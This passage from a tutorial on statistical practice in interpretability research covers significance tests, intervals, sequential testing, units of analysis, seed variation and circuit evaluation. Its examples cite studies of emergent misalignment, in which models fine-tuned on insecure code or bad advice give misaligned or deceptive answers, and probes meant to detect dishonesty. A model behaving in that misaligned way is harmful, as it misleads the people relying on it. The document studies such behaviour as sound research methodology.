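The minimum p-value of 0.10 applies only to tests that count arrangements of the data. Suppose three training runs in one condition have refusal rates of 10%, 11% and 12%, and three in the other have 50%, 51% and 52%. A t-test, which compares the gap between the averages with the spread inside each group, gives a p-value of about one in a million. It can go below 0.10 because it assumes that the variation between runs follows a bell curve, which six numbers are far too few to check. The conclusion is almost certainly right anyway, because the gap is forty times the spread, but a reader can see that without the test.

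Small experiments can also miss real effects on rare behaviour. If the unsteered model never refuses in ten attempts, four refusals in ten with steering give p = 0.087, and five are needed to get below 0.05 (p = 0.033). A feature that raised the refusal rate from zero to 30% would produce five or more refusals in ten attempts only about 15% of the time.

In this case, the researcher can add more unsteered requests, since the two groups don't have to be the same size and ordinary runs of a model usually take little compute. If the researcher adds 90 from the same pool and the model refuses none of them, the comparison becomes 3 out of 10 against 0 out of 100, and p falls from 0.21 to about 0.0006.

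### The same prompts in both conditions

A researcher can run the same prompt through a network with and without an intervention, so that differences between prompts aren't mistaken for the intervention's effect. The measured effect can still depend by chance on which prompts were chosen.

The simplest test for such pairs is the *sign test*, the coin-flip calculation from the ablation example in the opening section. For each prompt, the researcher records whether the score went up or down, leaving out prompts where it didn't change. If the intervention does nothing, the probability that the score rises on all five of five prompts is 1/32. The two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.0625, so a two-sided test with five prompts can never reach 0.05. Six rises out of six give a two-sided p-value of 0.031.

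McNemar's test compares paired yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a model refuses each prompt under two conditions. It uses only the prompts whose outcome changed, because prompts that the model refuses in both conditions or in neither give no evidence about the direction of an effect. When few outcomes changed, researchers can use the exact version, which is a sign test on those prompts.

The totals alone don't determine the result. If the researcher runs the same ten requests in both conditions and again finds 8 refusals against 2, any of these three tables could lie behind her figures:

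| Refused in both | Only when steered | Only when not steered | Refused in neither | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.109 |

A paper that reports only "8/10 against 2/10" for paired prompts leaves out how many prompts changed outcome in each direction, which a reader needs to check the claim. Fisher's exact test (p = 0.023) doesn't apply here because it assumes that the twenty outcomes are independent, whereas each of the ten prompts produced two of them.

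Pairing raises the p-value slightly in this tiny example, but it lowers the p-value a great deal when most prompts behave the same way in both conditions. Suppose the model refuses 50 of 100 requests with steering and 40 of 100 without. If the two conditions use separate sets of requests, Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.20. If they use the same 100 requests, and steering switches ten to refusal and none away from it, McNemar's test gives 0.002.

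### Shuffling the labels

Fisher's test is a special case of the *permutation test*. The researcher picks any measure of the difference between two conditions, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "steered" and "not steered" among the cases and recomputes the measure. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If the outcomes are yes or no and she goes through every possible shuffle, she gets exactly the same result as Fisher's test. The same procedure works for continuous outcomes, such as the probability the model gives to the first word of a refusal.

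Going through every shuffle is often impractical, so researchers usually draw about a thousand at random. They count the real arrangement as one of the shuffles, so 999 random shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001. For paired prompts, they shuffle the two labels within each pair, and each swap flips the sign of that pair's difference.

Whether a small experiment gives a significant result can depend on the measure chosen. *Introduction to Statistics for Research*, a set of teaching notes hosted by the University of York, illustrates the sign test with a trial in which twelve angina patients took the drug pronethalol and a placebo for four weeks each. Eleven patients had fewer attacks on the drug, so the sign test gives p = 0.006. But the twelfth had 348 attacks on the drug and 323 on the placebo, while the others had between 2 and 42 fewer on the drug. The average reduction across all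 twelve was 7.7 attacks. Of the 4,096 ways to assign signs to the twelve differences, 440 give an average at least that far from zero, so a permutation test on the average gives p = 0.11.

Both calculations are correct. The trial gives good evidence that most such patients have fewer attacks on the drug, but poor evidence that the drug lowers the average number of attacks, because one patient with hundreds of attacks outweighs several others. Similarly, an intervention that slightly raises the refusal rate on nine prompts and sharply lowers it on a tenth gives good evidence of an increase on most such prompts, but poor evidence of an increase in the average. The researcher should choose the measure that matches her claim before seeing the results.

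Permutation tests also guard against effects created by the analysis itself. Suppose a researcher tries steering at thirty layers and reports the one with the largest gap between conditions. If she repeats the whole analysis on each shuffle of the labels, including the choice of layer, each shuffled result is also the largest of thirty gaps, so the comparison is fair. Shuffling only at the chosen layer would not account for the search. The shuffles must also preserve any grouping in the data, such as several answers to one prompt.

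### Intervals for small samples

To estimate how much steering changes the refusal rate, the researcher needs an interval, and the formula most people reach for breaks down in small samples. For a proportion p̂ observed in n trials, the textbook 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of independent observations follows a bell curve more closely as their number grows. With few observations, the approximation can be poor. For 8 refusals out of 10, the formula gives a range of 55% to 105%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. For 0 out of 10, it gives 0% to 0%, although ten requests can't establish that the model never refuses.

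Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how reliable confidence intervals are for small language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the textbook formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. The paper gives no sample size above which the textbook formula becomes safe, because this depends on the problem.

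The textbook interval for a difference between two proportions can reverse a study's conclusion. If one condition produces 3 refusals in 10 trials and the other produces none in 10, the interval runs from 2 to 58 percentage points. Because it excludes zero, a researcher who relied on it would report a significant effect, although Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21. The formula adds no uncertainty for the group with no refusals, as though its true refusal rate were known to be zero.

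Better intervals take one line of code. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval contains every true rate that the data do not reject. For 8 out of 10, it runs from 44% to 97%. It tends to be too wide, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples and here gives 49% to 94%. For the difference between two separate groups, Robert Newcombe's interval combines the two Wilson intervals. It gives 16 to 80 points for 8 against 2, and −4 to 60 points for 3 against 0. So the first experiment is evidence that steering has some effect, but it barely narrows down the size of that effect.

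For comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation instead. It starts by treating every refusal rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely in each condition, then updates on the data and gives the probability that one rate is higher than the other. For 3 refusals against 0, this probability is about 95%, which sounds much more encouraging than p = 0.21.

The Bayesian method's starting assumption explains much of the difference. It gives no weight to the possibility that the two rates are exactly equal, and it treats large differences as ordinary. By contrast, Bowyer and colleagues cite a 1969 result by Patricia Altham that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis that starts by assuming near-perfect performance in one condition and near-total failure in the other. The Bayesian method's assumption is reasonable for two chat models, which surely differ at least a little. It is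 much too generous for a feature picked from a dictionary of thousands, most of which have nothing to do with refusals. The simulations also favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because the true rates were drawn from the same uniform distribution it assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues varied that distribution, the method still generally did no worse than the textbook formula.

### When a test is worth running

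Cox (1982), in *Statistical Significance Tests*, separates methods that describe data, such as tables and graphs, from those that use probability. He considers descriptive methods very important for presenting conclusions, and values probabilistic methods partly because they help prevent people from reading too much into limited data. So it makes sense to ask how easily someone could read too much into a given experiment.

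Small experiments are most likely to mislead when outcomes are noisy and the behaviour also occurs without the intervention. If a model refuses 2 times in 10 at baseline and 5 times in 10 with steering, Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.35, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Modest differences like this can't be judged by eye and need a statistical test. Any claim that one method beats another, such as "our steering vectors cause more refusals than theirs", also needs a test, because it is a claim about a difference in averages and people will use it to choose a tool.

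For an existence claim, a test of two small groups may address the wrong question. Suppose a model prints a particular twelve-digit number on 3 of 10 prompts when steered, and on none of 10 unsteered prompts. Fisher's test still gives p = 0.21, because it uses only the counts. It allows for the possibility that the model prints this number on about 15% of prompts with or without steering, which is absurd. Even one such case would be persuasive, provided that the number wasn't in the prompt. If the behaviour is a refusal, the same 3 out of 10 is weak evidence, since models sometimes refuse without steering. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance of an accidental success, which the researcher has to measure for ordinary behaviour, preferably with far more than ten control runs.

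Hypothesis tests also add little when a researcher is exploring which features deserve attention, because they can follow up the promising features on new prompts.

A p-value adds little when an effect is large in every case. If the model refuses 10 out of 10 requests with steering and 0 out of 10 without, p is about 0.00001, but it is more useful to report the interval for the difference, about 61 to 100 percentage points, and to show all twenty answers. With continuous scores, a plot with one line per prompt can show whether the effect was similar throughout or large on some prompts and small on others.

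### How small a p-value to aim for

In 2025, Paul Bogdan, a psychologist and neuroscientist who has also worked on mechanistic interpretability, advised researchers in the field not to settle for p = 0.02. Because data is usually easy to collect, he recommended that anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 collect more and aim for p < 0.001. True effects tested with adequate samples tend to produce small p-values, as explained in the opening section, and a result that reaches p < 0.05 under only one of several reasonable tests is weak evidence.

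His main evidence comes from Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021). *Predicting replicability* pooled 103 findings from four projects that had repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for those with larger p-values. A replication generally counted as successful if it found a significant effect in the same direction, although one project set a much stricter threshold.

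These percentages are not the odds that an interpretability result is true. Social-science journals have long preferred significant results, so a published p of 0.02 may come from one of many attempts, with the rest unpublished. A p of 0.02 deserves more trust if the researcher would have reported the experiment whatever the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that some failed replications may also have missed real effects. This probably doesn't explain most failures, though. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), replications of 274 claims had a median power of 99.6%, and only 55% of the claims held up.

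Bogdan's advice is right for the steering experiment, since twenty more requests would take only a few minutes. If the refusal rates stayed at 80% and 20%, the counts would be 16 out of 20 and 4 out of 20, and p would drop from 0.023 to about 0.0004. If the first result was mostly luck, the gap would probably shrink.

The advice is much harder to follow when each observation is an expensive training run. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing some documents from the training data prevents the refusal feature from forming. They have to train several models on each version of the data, and six runs may use up the budget. With three runs on each side, complete separation gives p = 0.10, and reaching 0.008 would take two more runs on each side. Matching the runs by random seed and applying a sign test would raise the lowest possible p-value to 0.25, which requires all three pairs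 to differ in the same direction.

Bogdan's article for the Association for Psychological Science, *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*, describes his analysis of 240,000 psychology papers, which found that results have grown statistically stronger since the mid-2000s. Studies of memory, his own speciality, still tend to report weaker results than questionnaire studies of personality, partly because they cost more to run. He adds that few people would conclude that psychologists should study memory less.

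The same reasoning applies to training runs. If the two conditions separate cleanly in all three comparisons, the result is worth publishing, with all six runs shown and the claim worded as provisional. The researcher can also make better use of each run, for instance by measuring the refusal rate on thousands of prompts so that measurement error adds little to the variation between runs. The sample size is still six, however many prompts she uses. If smaller models show the same effect, she can train many more of them, but her claim would then be about smaller models.

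### Testing as the data come in

Collecting more data after an unconvincing result and testing again at the same threshold raises the false-positive rate. A researcher who tests after every few prompts and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 has many chances to get that result by luck, so her false-positive rate exceeds 5%.

Bogdan estimates the damage as fairly mild. He writes that testing after every one of up to 100 observations gives a false positive about 12% of the time. Published calculations put it much higher. Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reproduces figures that Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out in 1969 for a test repeated after every matched pair:

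| Pairs tested so far | False positives, yes-or-no preferences | False positives, bell-curve measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The 5.5% is easy to check by hand with the sign test. If there is no effect, a researcher who runs the test after every pair can reach p < 0.05 within ten pairs in two ways. Either the first six pairs all point the same way, which has probability 2/64, or eight of the first nine agree and the exception is among the first six, which has probability 12/512. These probabilities add up to 5.5%. The yes-or-no figures stay lower because the sign test can't reach significance with fewer than six pairs.

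Simulations support the higher range. The online notes *Stopping rules* report 32% false positives for a test after every new observation, 20% for a test after every tenth and 11% for only three tests. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* gives 26.1% for testing after every observation. So three tests produce a false positive rate of roughly 12%, and a hundred tests produce two or three times that rate.

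Bogdan suggests a stricter threshold, p < 0.01, which he expects to keep the overall false-positive rate near 5% across 100 looks at the data. A stricter threshold is the right idea, but this one is again too lenient. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's finding that ten looks need a threshold of 0.0107 to keep the overall rate at 5%. In Ludbrook's table of adjusted thresholds, the figure for twenty looks is 0.008, so a hundred looks would need an even lower threshold.

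McPherson also wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of their looks at the data in advance. For laboratory work, Ludbrook recommends an older method by Armitage. The experimenter adds one matched pair at a time and stops when the running tally of preferences crosses a boundary set beforehand. Ludbrook once used it to compare a preservative for cut roses with rainwater. With boundaries set for a 5% error rate, the trial stopped at the eleventh pair in favor of the preservative, and rainwater had done better in only one pair. With boundaries set for 1%, it ran to 23 pairs and ended without a significant difference.

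He thinks the method suits experiments where matched pairs are almost unlimited and results arrive quickly. Both are true of prompts. A simpler option is to retest once on fresh prompts, as for a hand-picked example, with the sample size fixed beforehand. This takes more prompts than a sequential design but needs no special tables.

### Claims of no difference

A researcher who finds no refusals in 20 steered requests may be tempted to write that the feature doesn't cause refusals. If the true refusal rate is r, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

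1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which comes to about 14% for n = 20. Her data therefore can't rule out, at the one-sided 95% level, that steering makes the model refuse one request in eight. For larger n, this bound is close to 3/n. To push it below 1% she would need 299 requests without a single refusal.

A non-significant result from a small experiment is weak evidence that the two conditions do not differ. If an effect appears in 3 of 10 trials under one condition and 0 of 10 under the other, p = 0.21, but the confidence interval for the difference extends to 60 percentage points, so a large difference remains possible.

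Some claims assert that two conditions are the same, for example that ablating a component leaves a model's refusal rate unchanged. *Equivalence testing* is the right tool for these claims. Before looking at the data, the researcher sets a margin, the largest difference she considers too small to matter. She then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of the first is that the ablation raises the refusal rate by at least the margin, and the null hypothesis of the second is that it lowers the rate by at least the margin. If both tests reject at the 0.05 level, she can claim equivalence within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

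An equivalence test keeps a small, noisy experiment from passing as evidence for "no difference". Suppose a model refuses 5 out of 10 requests with an ablation and 5 out of 10 without it. An ordinary test gives p = 1, but the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 33 points in each direction. If refusal rates are near 50%, a researcher would need about 135 requests in each condition to show that the rates differ by less than 10 points, even if the observed rates matched exactly. To have an 80% chance of showing this when there is truly no difference, the researcher would need about 430 in each condition.

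Pairing the prompts means she needs far fewer requests. If she runs 200 requests under both conditions with greedy decoding and none switches between refusal and answer, the zero-event bound implies that at most about 1.5% of such requests would switch.

The equivalence margin needs a justification that doesn't depend on the result, because with a margin as wide as 40 points, researchers can declare two conditions equivalent after only ten requests in each.

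## What counts as one independent observation

Every test and interval in the previous section depends on the number of observations and assumes that they are independent, meaning that knowing one result does not help predict another. This number is easy to get wrong in interpretability. Suppose a researcher steers a model on ten prompts, draws five answers to each and measures a feature on all 200 tokens of every answer. She has 10,000 measurements but only ten prompts, and if those prompts are unusual, all the measurements will be too.

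### Tokens, responses, prompts and runs

Interpretability data are usually nested. Tokens belong to responses, responses to prompts, prompts to task families such as algebra or medical advice, and all of them to the training run that produced the model. Measurements from the same group tend to resemble each other. For example, tokens in one response share a topic and style, and answers to one prompt share its difficulty.

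*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) defines the *unit of analysis* as the level at which a researcher draws her inference, which can be higher than the level at which she records data. Treating a model's individual responses as if they were independent participants is *pseudoreplication*. The right unit therefore depends on how far the researcher wants her claim to reach:

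| The claim covers | Count |
|---|---|
| Other answers to this prompt | Responses |
| Other prompts of this kind | Prompts |
| Other kinds of task | Task families |
| Other models from the same training recipe | Training runs |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, its score would typically change by about five on another 100 questions from the same source, so a gap of two is very weak evidence that B is better in general. Rerunning the models on the same questions can't measure this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of questions.

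### A probe that recognises the response

Bogdan measured how much the tokens of one response have in common. He ran R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and recorded the layer-10 activations at every token of its responses, which gave him over 10,000 examples. He then trained a linear classifier to tell which of the 50 responses a token came from. It was right for over 90% of the tokens held out of training, compared with 2% for guessing. He worried that accuracy this high might be due to an error, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

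This similarity makes ordinary cross-validation unreliable. In the five-fold version, a researcher shuffles her examples into five parts, or folds, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. Suppose she wants to know whether the model represents, partway through a response, that its final answer will be wrong. She labels each token by whether its response ended in a correct answer, so all tokens in a response have the same label. If a response has 200 tokens, shuffling puts about 160 in the training set and 40 in the test set. The probe can learn what each of the 50 responses looks like and which label goes with it. It would then score very well without having found any sign of error, and might do no better than chance on new responses.

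*Group cross-validation* keeps all the tokens of a response in the same fold, so the researcher always tests the probe on responses it wasn't trained on. If one response could reveal the answer for another, both should be in the same fold. For example, all responses to the same question should be kept together. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which compares human and machine writing, puts each author's texts in the same fold as the machine-written texts matched to that author.

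Grouping corrects the test but doesn't change the training. A probe can still learn quirks of particular responses, and doing so will now lower its score. Bogdan once dealt with this by keeping only one data point per response.

Leakage between folds can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test example the training example's label. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24%, well below chance, and rose to 56% when both members of each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

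Grouping sometimes makes almost no difference. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tested probes that detect errors in reasoning traces, using AUC (the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one). Ordinary and grouped cross-validation gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other for all five models. This is good evidence that the probes weren't just identifying the underlying problems, and the check takes little work.

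### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent measurements that would estimate an average as precisely as the grouped measurements do:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of measurements, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two measurements from the same group. If ρ is 0, the measurements are independent and N_eff equals N. If ρ is 1, the measurements within each group are identical and N_eff is the number of groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces the denominator to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who called it the design effect.

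If a researcher has 20 responses of 500 tokens each and ρ is 0.2, then N is 10,000 and the denominator is 1 + 499 × 0.2 = 100.8, so she has about 99 effective observations. Longer responses would hardly help, because with 20 responses N_eff cannot exceed 20/0.2 = 100. Ten tokens per response would already give her about 71. If she spread the same 10,000 tokens evenly over 100 responses, she would have about 481.

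Ignoring the grouping in this example makes the standard error, the typical error of the estimated average, about ten times too small. If she compared ten such responses from each of two conditions that didn't differ, and treated every token as independent, she would find p < 0.05 about 85% of the time.

The formula assumes groups of equal size and the same correlation between any two tokens in a response, although neighbouring tokens are usually more alike than distant ones. It also assumes that the comparison is between responses. If the researcher instead compares nouns with verbs within each response, whatever the tokens share largely cancels out.

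It is often simpler to average the tokens in each response and run the test on the 20 averages. These can be as informative as 99 independent tokens, because an average over 500 tokens is less noisy than a single token.

### Clustered standard errors

Researchers can also correct for grouping without estimating ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought *clustered standard errors* from the social sciences to language model evaluations. If s_i is the score on question i, s̄ the average score and n the number of questions, then

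SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions from the same group. When questions in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

Miller computed both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM asks the same mathematics questions in several languages. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio between the two errors gives the effective sample size in the last column:

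| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |

Miller measured the threefold gap on questions that share a passage, but *evalci* (2026), a Python library that calculates these errors, attributes it to repeated answers to the same question.

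When a model answers each question several times, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error across those averages. Extra answers reduce the noise within a question but not the variation between questions. If the model's success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a second answer to every question cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The gain can be larger when two models are compared on the same questions. Wang found that noise in the answers typically exceeds noise from the choice of questions in such comparisons, so averaging several answers makes them much more sensitive.

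Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests at the 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. With 20 responses, testing the averages directly is safer.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much the correction can matter. It investigates *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Of the fine-tuned models' 2,100 answers, 27.7% were misaligned. There were three models, each from a separate training run, and each answered 8 questions 50 times and 75 other questions 4 times. Treating the answers as independent would give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points either way. Nadaf instead treats the question as the independent unit and reports a 95%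 interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, about as wide as the interval from 170 independent answers.

### Eighteen responses out of twenty

Bogdan and his colleagues faced the same choice of unit in a study of 20 chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. For each chain, they built two matrices that estimate how strongly each sentence influences the others. The first used changes in the model's scores for possible next tokens, and the second used the text itself. They expected the two matrices to be correlated.

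They computed the correlation separately for each response, and it was positive in 18 of 20. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.0004 under the sign test.

They could instead have pooled the elements of all the matrices, well over 100,000 in total, and computed one correlation. Bogdan illustrates the danger with a hypothetical case in which the correlation is positive in 11 responses and negative in 9. Counting responses gives p = 0.82, and switching one positive response to negative would produce a tie. If each response has 10,000 elements, pooling gives 110,000 elements for the hypothesis and 90,000 against, which looks decisive.

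Pooling elements across responses causes other problems too. The elements of one matrix aren't independent, since each sentence affects a whole row and column. A matrix with 40,000 elements describes only about 200 sentences. The real matrices had between 1,000 and 40,000 elements, so the longest response would have had forty times the weight of the shortest. If some responses had higher values in both matrices than others did, the pooled correlation could be positive even if the matrices were unrelated within every response.

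Counting signs ignores how strong each correlation is, so the team also reported the average correlation across responses. A multilevel regression models variation within and between responses together. Bogdan considers it technically more proper, but he thinks most interpretability readers would find it harder to follow.

### One training run in each condition

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asks each copy 5,000 different questions. The first gives misaligned answers to 12% and the second to 8%. A test across questions gives a p-value far below one in a billion, so these two models almost certainly differ on questions of this kind.

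The result doesn't show that the insecure code caused the difference, because two runs on the same data with different random seeds might have differed just as much. She assigned the type of code to whole training runs, so the sample size is again the number of runs, which is one in each condition. A permutation test then has only two possible arrangements, which are equally extreme, so p is 1.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice gave misaligned answers 34.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% for one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, with eight answers to each of 168 prompts. These rates don't establish that financial advice causes more misalignment, because the paper tests only one model for each kind of advice.

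How much the training seed matters depends on the outcome being measured. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. The questions were fixed and the decoding was greedy, so the 7.7-point range came from training. This variation invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

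Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If 4.4 is right, detecting a 6.3-point effect with 90% power would take about 11 runs in each condition. The median length of the models' reasoning also varied, at 132, 148 and 152 words, but the original model's median was 1,010. Seed noise can't plausibly explain a drop that large, so a single run would have been convincing evidence of it.

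*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 11 open models with two seeds each and found a similar contrast. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's alignment measure shifted by +0.33 with one seed (p = 0.057) and by −0.37 with the other (p = 0.038). A researcher with only the second run could have published a significant effect that has the wrong sign or doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.1's measure shifted by +3.06 and +4.42, with p below 0.001 both times.

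A claim about a training method may need to account for the choice of both seed and test examples. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish an *artifact* (one trained model) from the *procedure* that produced it. They trained Google's language model BERT with 25 seeds and measured the correlation between its handling of pronouns and the gender balance of 60 occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds.

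They then swapped gendered pronouns in the training text to reduce the bias, and compared continuing to train the existing models on this text with training new models on it from scratch. Training from scratch appeared to reduce the bias slightly more. A bootstrap test of this difference gave p = 0.005 when it resampled only the seeds, p = 0.053 when it resampled only the occupations, and p = 0.132 when it resampled both. The first result applies only to these 60 occupations, and the second only to these 25 seeds. A general claim about the two methods has to use the p-value from resampling both.

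Repeated runs also have to redo the random steps that the claim covers. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the seed of a final training stage, with every run starting from the same point, and notes that the results do not measure variation in the full pipeline. Within one stage, which random step the seed changes may matter less. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of a small model's loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did, with five models in each case.

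Small models need little enough compute that researchers can do enough runs for a test. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on four versions of its data, with five seeds each, and lists all 20 results. The measured shift was between +0.66 and +0.84 in the "amplified" condition and between −0.02 and +0.06 in the control condition. Every amplified run had a larger shift than every control run, which gives p = 0.008 when each run counts as one observation. All 20 runs started from the same pretrained model, so the result is only about fine-tuning that model.

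This is often too expensive for larger projects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations, and acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between runs. Many separate runs support its finding that deception rose fairly consistently across models, so that finding is safer than a comparison of two particular combinations. As a cheap substitute for extra seeds, *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes using the variation in scores among the last few checkpoints of one run. This captures fluctuation late in training, but it can't show that another run would have reached a different result, as the run with 68.7 did in the Greek experiment.

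Probes can detect a difference between training runs instead of the property of interest. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned an "honest" copy of each of five models on correct answers and a "dishonest" copy on incorrect ones. Probes separated the copies' activations almost perfectly, and keeping each question in a single fold lowered the AUC by at most 0.019. But probes also separated two control copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty, with an AUC of at least 0.99 from the first layer. A probe for dishonesty might therefore be detecting which fine-tuned copy produced the activations.

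Zolfaghari found little overlap between the direction that separates the control copies and the one that separates honest from dishonest copies, which suggests that the second probe detects more than the difference between control copies. A more direct check would be group cross-validation by training run, in which the researcher trains the probe on several honest and several dishonest copies, then tests it on copies from held-out runs.

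## Statistical tests of a proposed circuit

Someone who proposes a circuit usually means that its components can do the task, that the rest of the model cannot, and that every component is needed. A circuit can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so researchers test each condition separately.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. One example opens with Mary and John going to the store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the correct completion is the indirect object, "Mary". The paper proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

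The team measured performance by the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model M has an average logit difference of F(M) = 3.56. To run the circuit C alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps grammatical information but removes information about which name is repeated.

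*Faithfulness* requires the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but the model also uses C₂. *Completeness* therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset K of the circuit,

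|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, where "∖K" means "with K removed". If K is C₁, the circuit has nothing left while the model still works, which exposes the omission. GPT-2 small has redundancy of this sort. When the team removed all the name movers, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over their job.

Completeness must hold for every subset of the circuit, so one bad subset refutes it, but even 26 heads have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads and found small gaps. They then built subsets by repeatedly adding the node that widened the gap most, and found gaps of up to 3.09. The circuit is therefore incomplete, which random sampling alone would not have shown.

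*Minimality* requires that for every node v in the circuit C, there is a set K of other nodes such that removing v after K changes performance substantially, meaning |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large. Every node passed, but removing some of them changed performance by only about 1% of the full model's score.

The team also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that make the right answer less likely. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it was easier to prove incomplete. A researcher comparing the two on faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete one.

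A circuit that does well on average can also fail badly on some inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far a circuit's output probabilities were from the full model's. For the indirect-object circuit, the divergence averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64 in the worst case. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and they suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their million test cases paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, so they suggest counting the cases as 1,000 independent samples.

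*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) traces part of this problem to the usual search method, which averages each component's importance over all examples of a task and returns one circuit. The method does not check whether the model handles all the examples in the same way.

### Causal scrubbing

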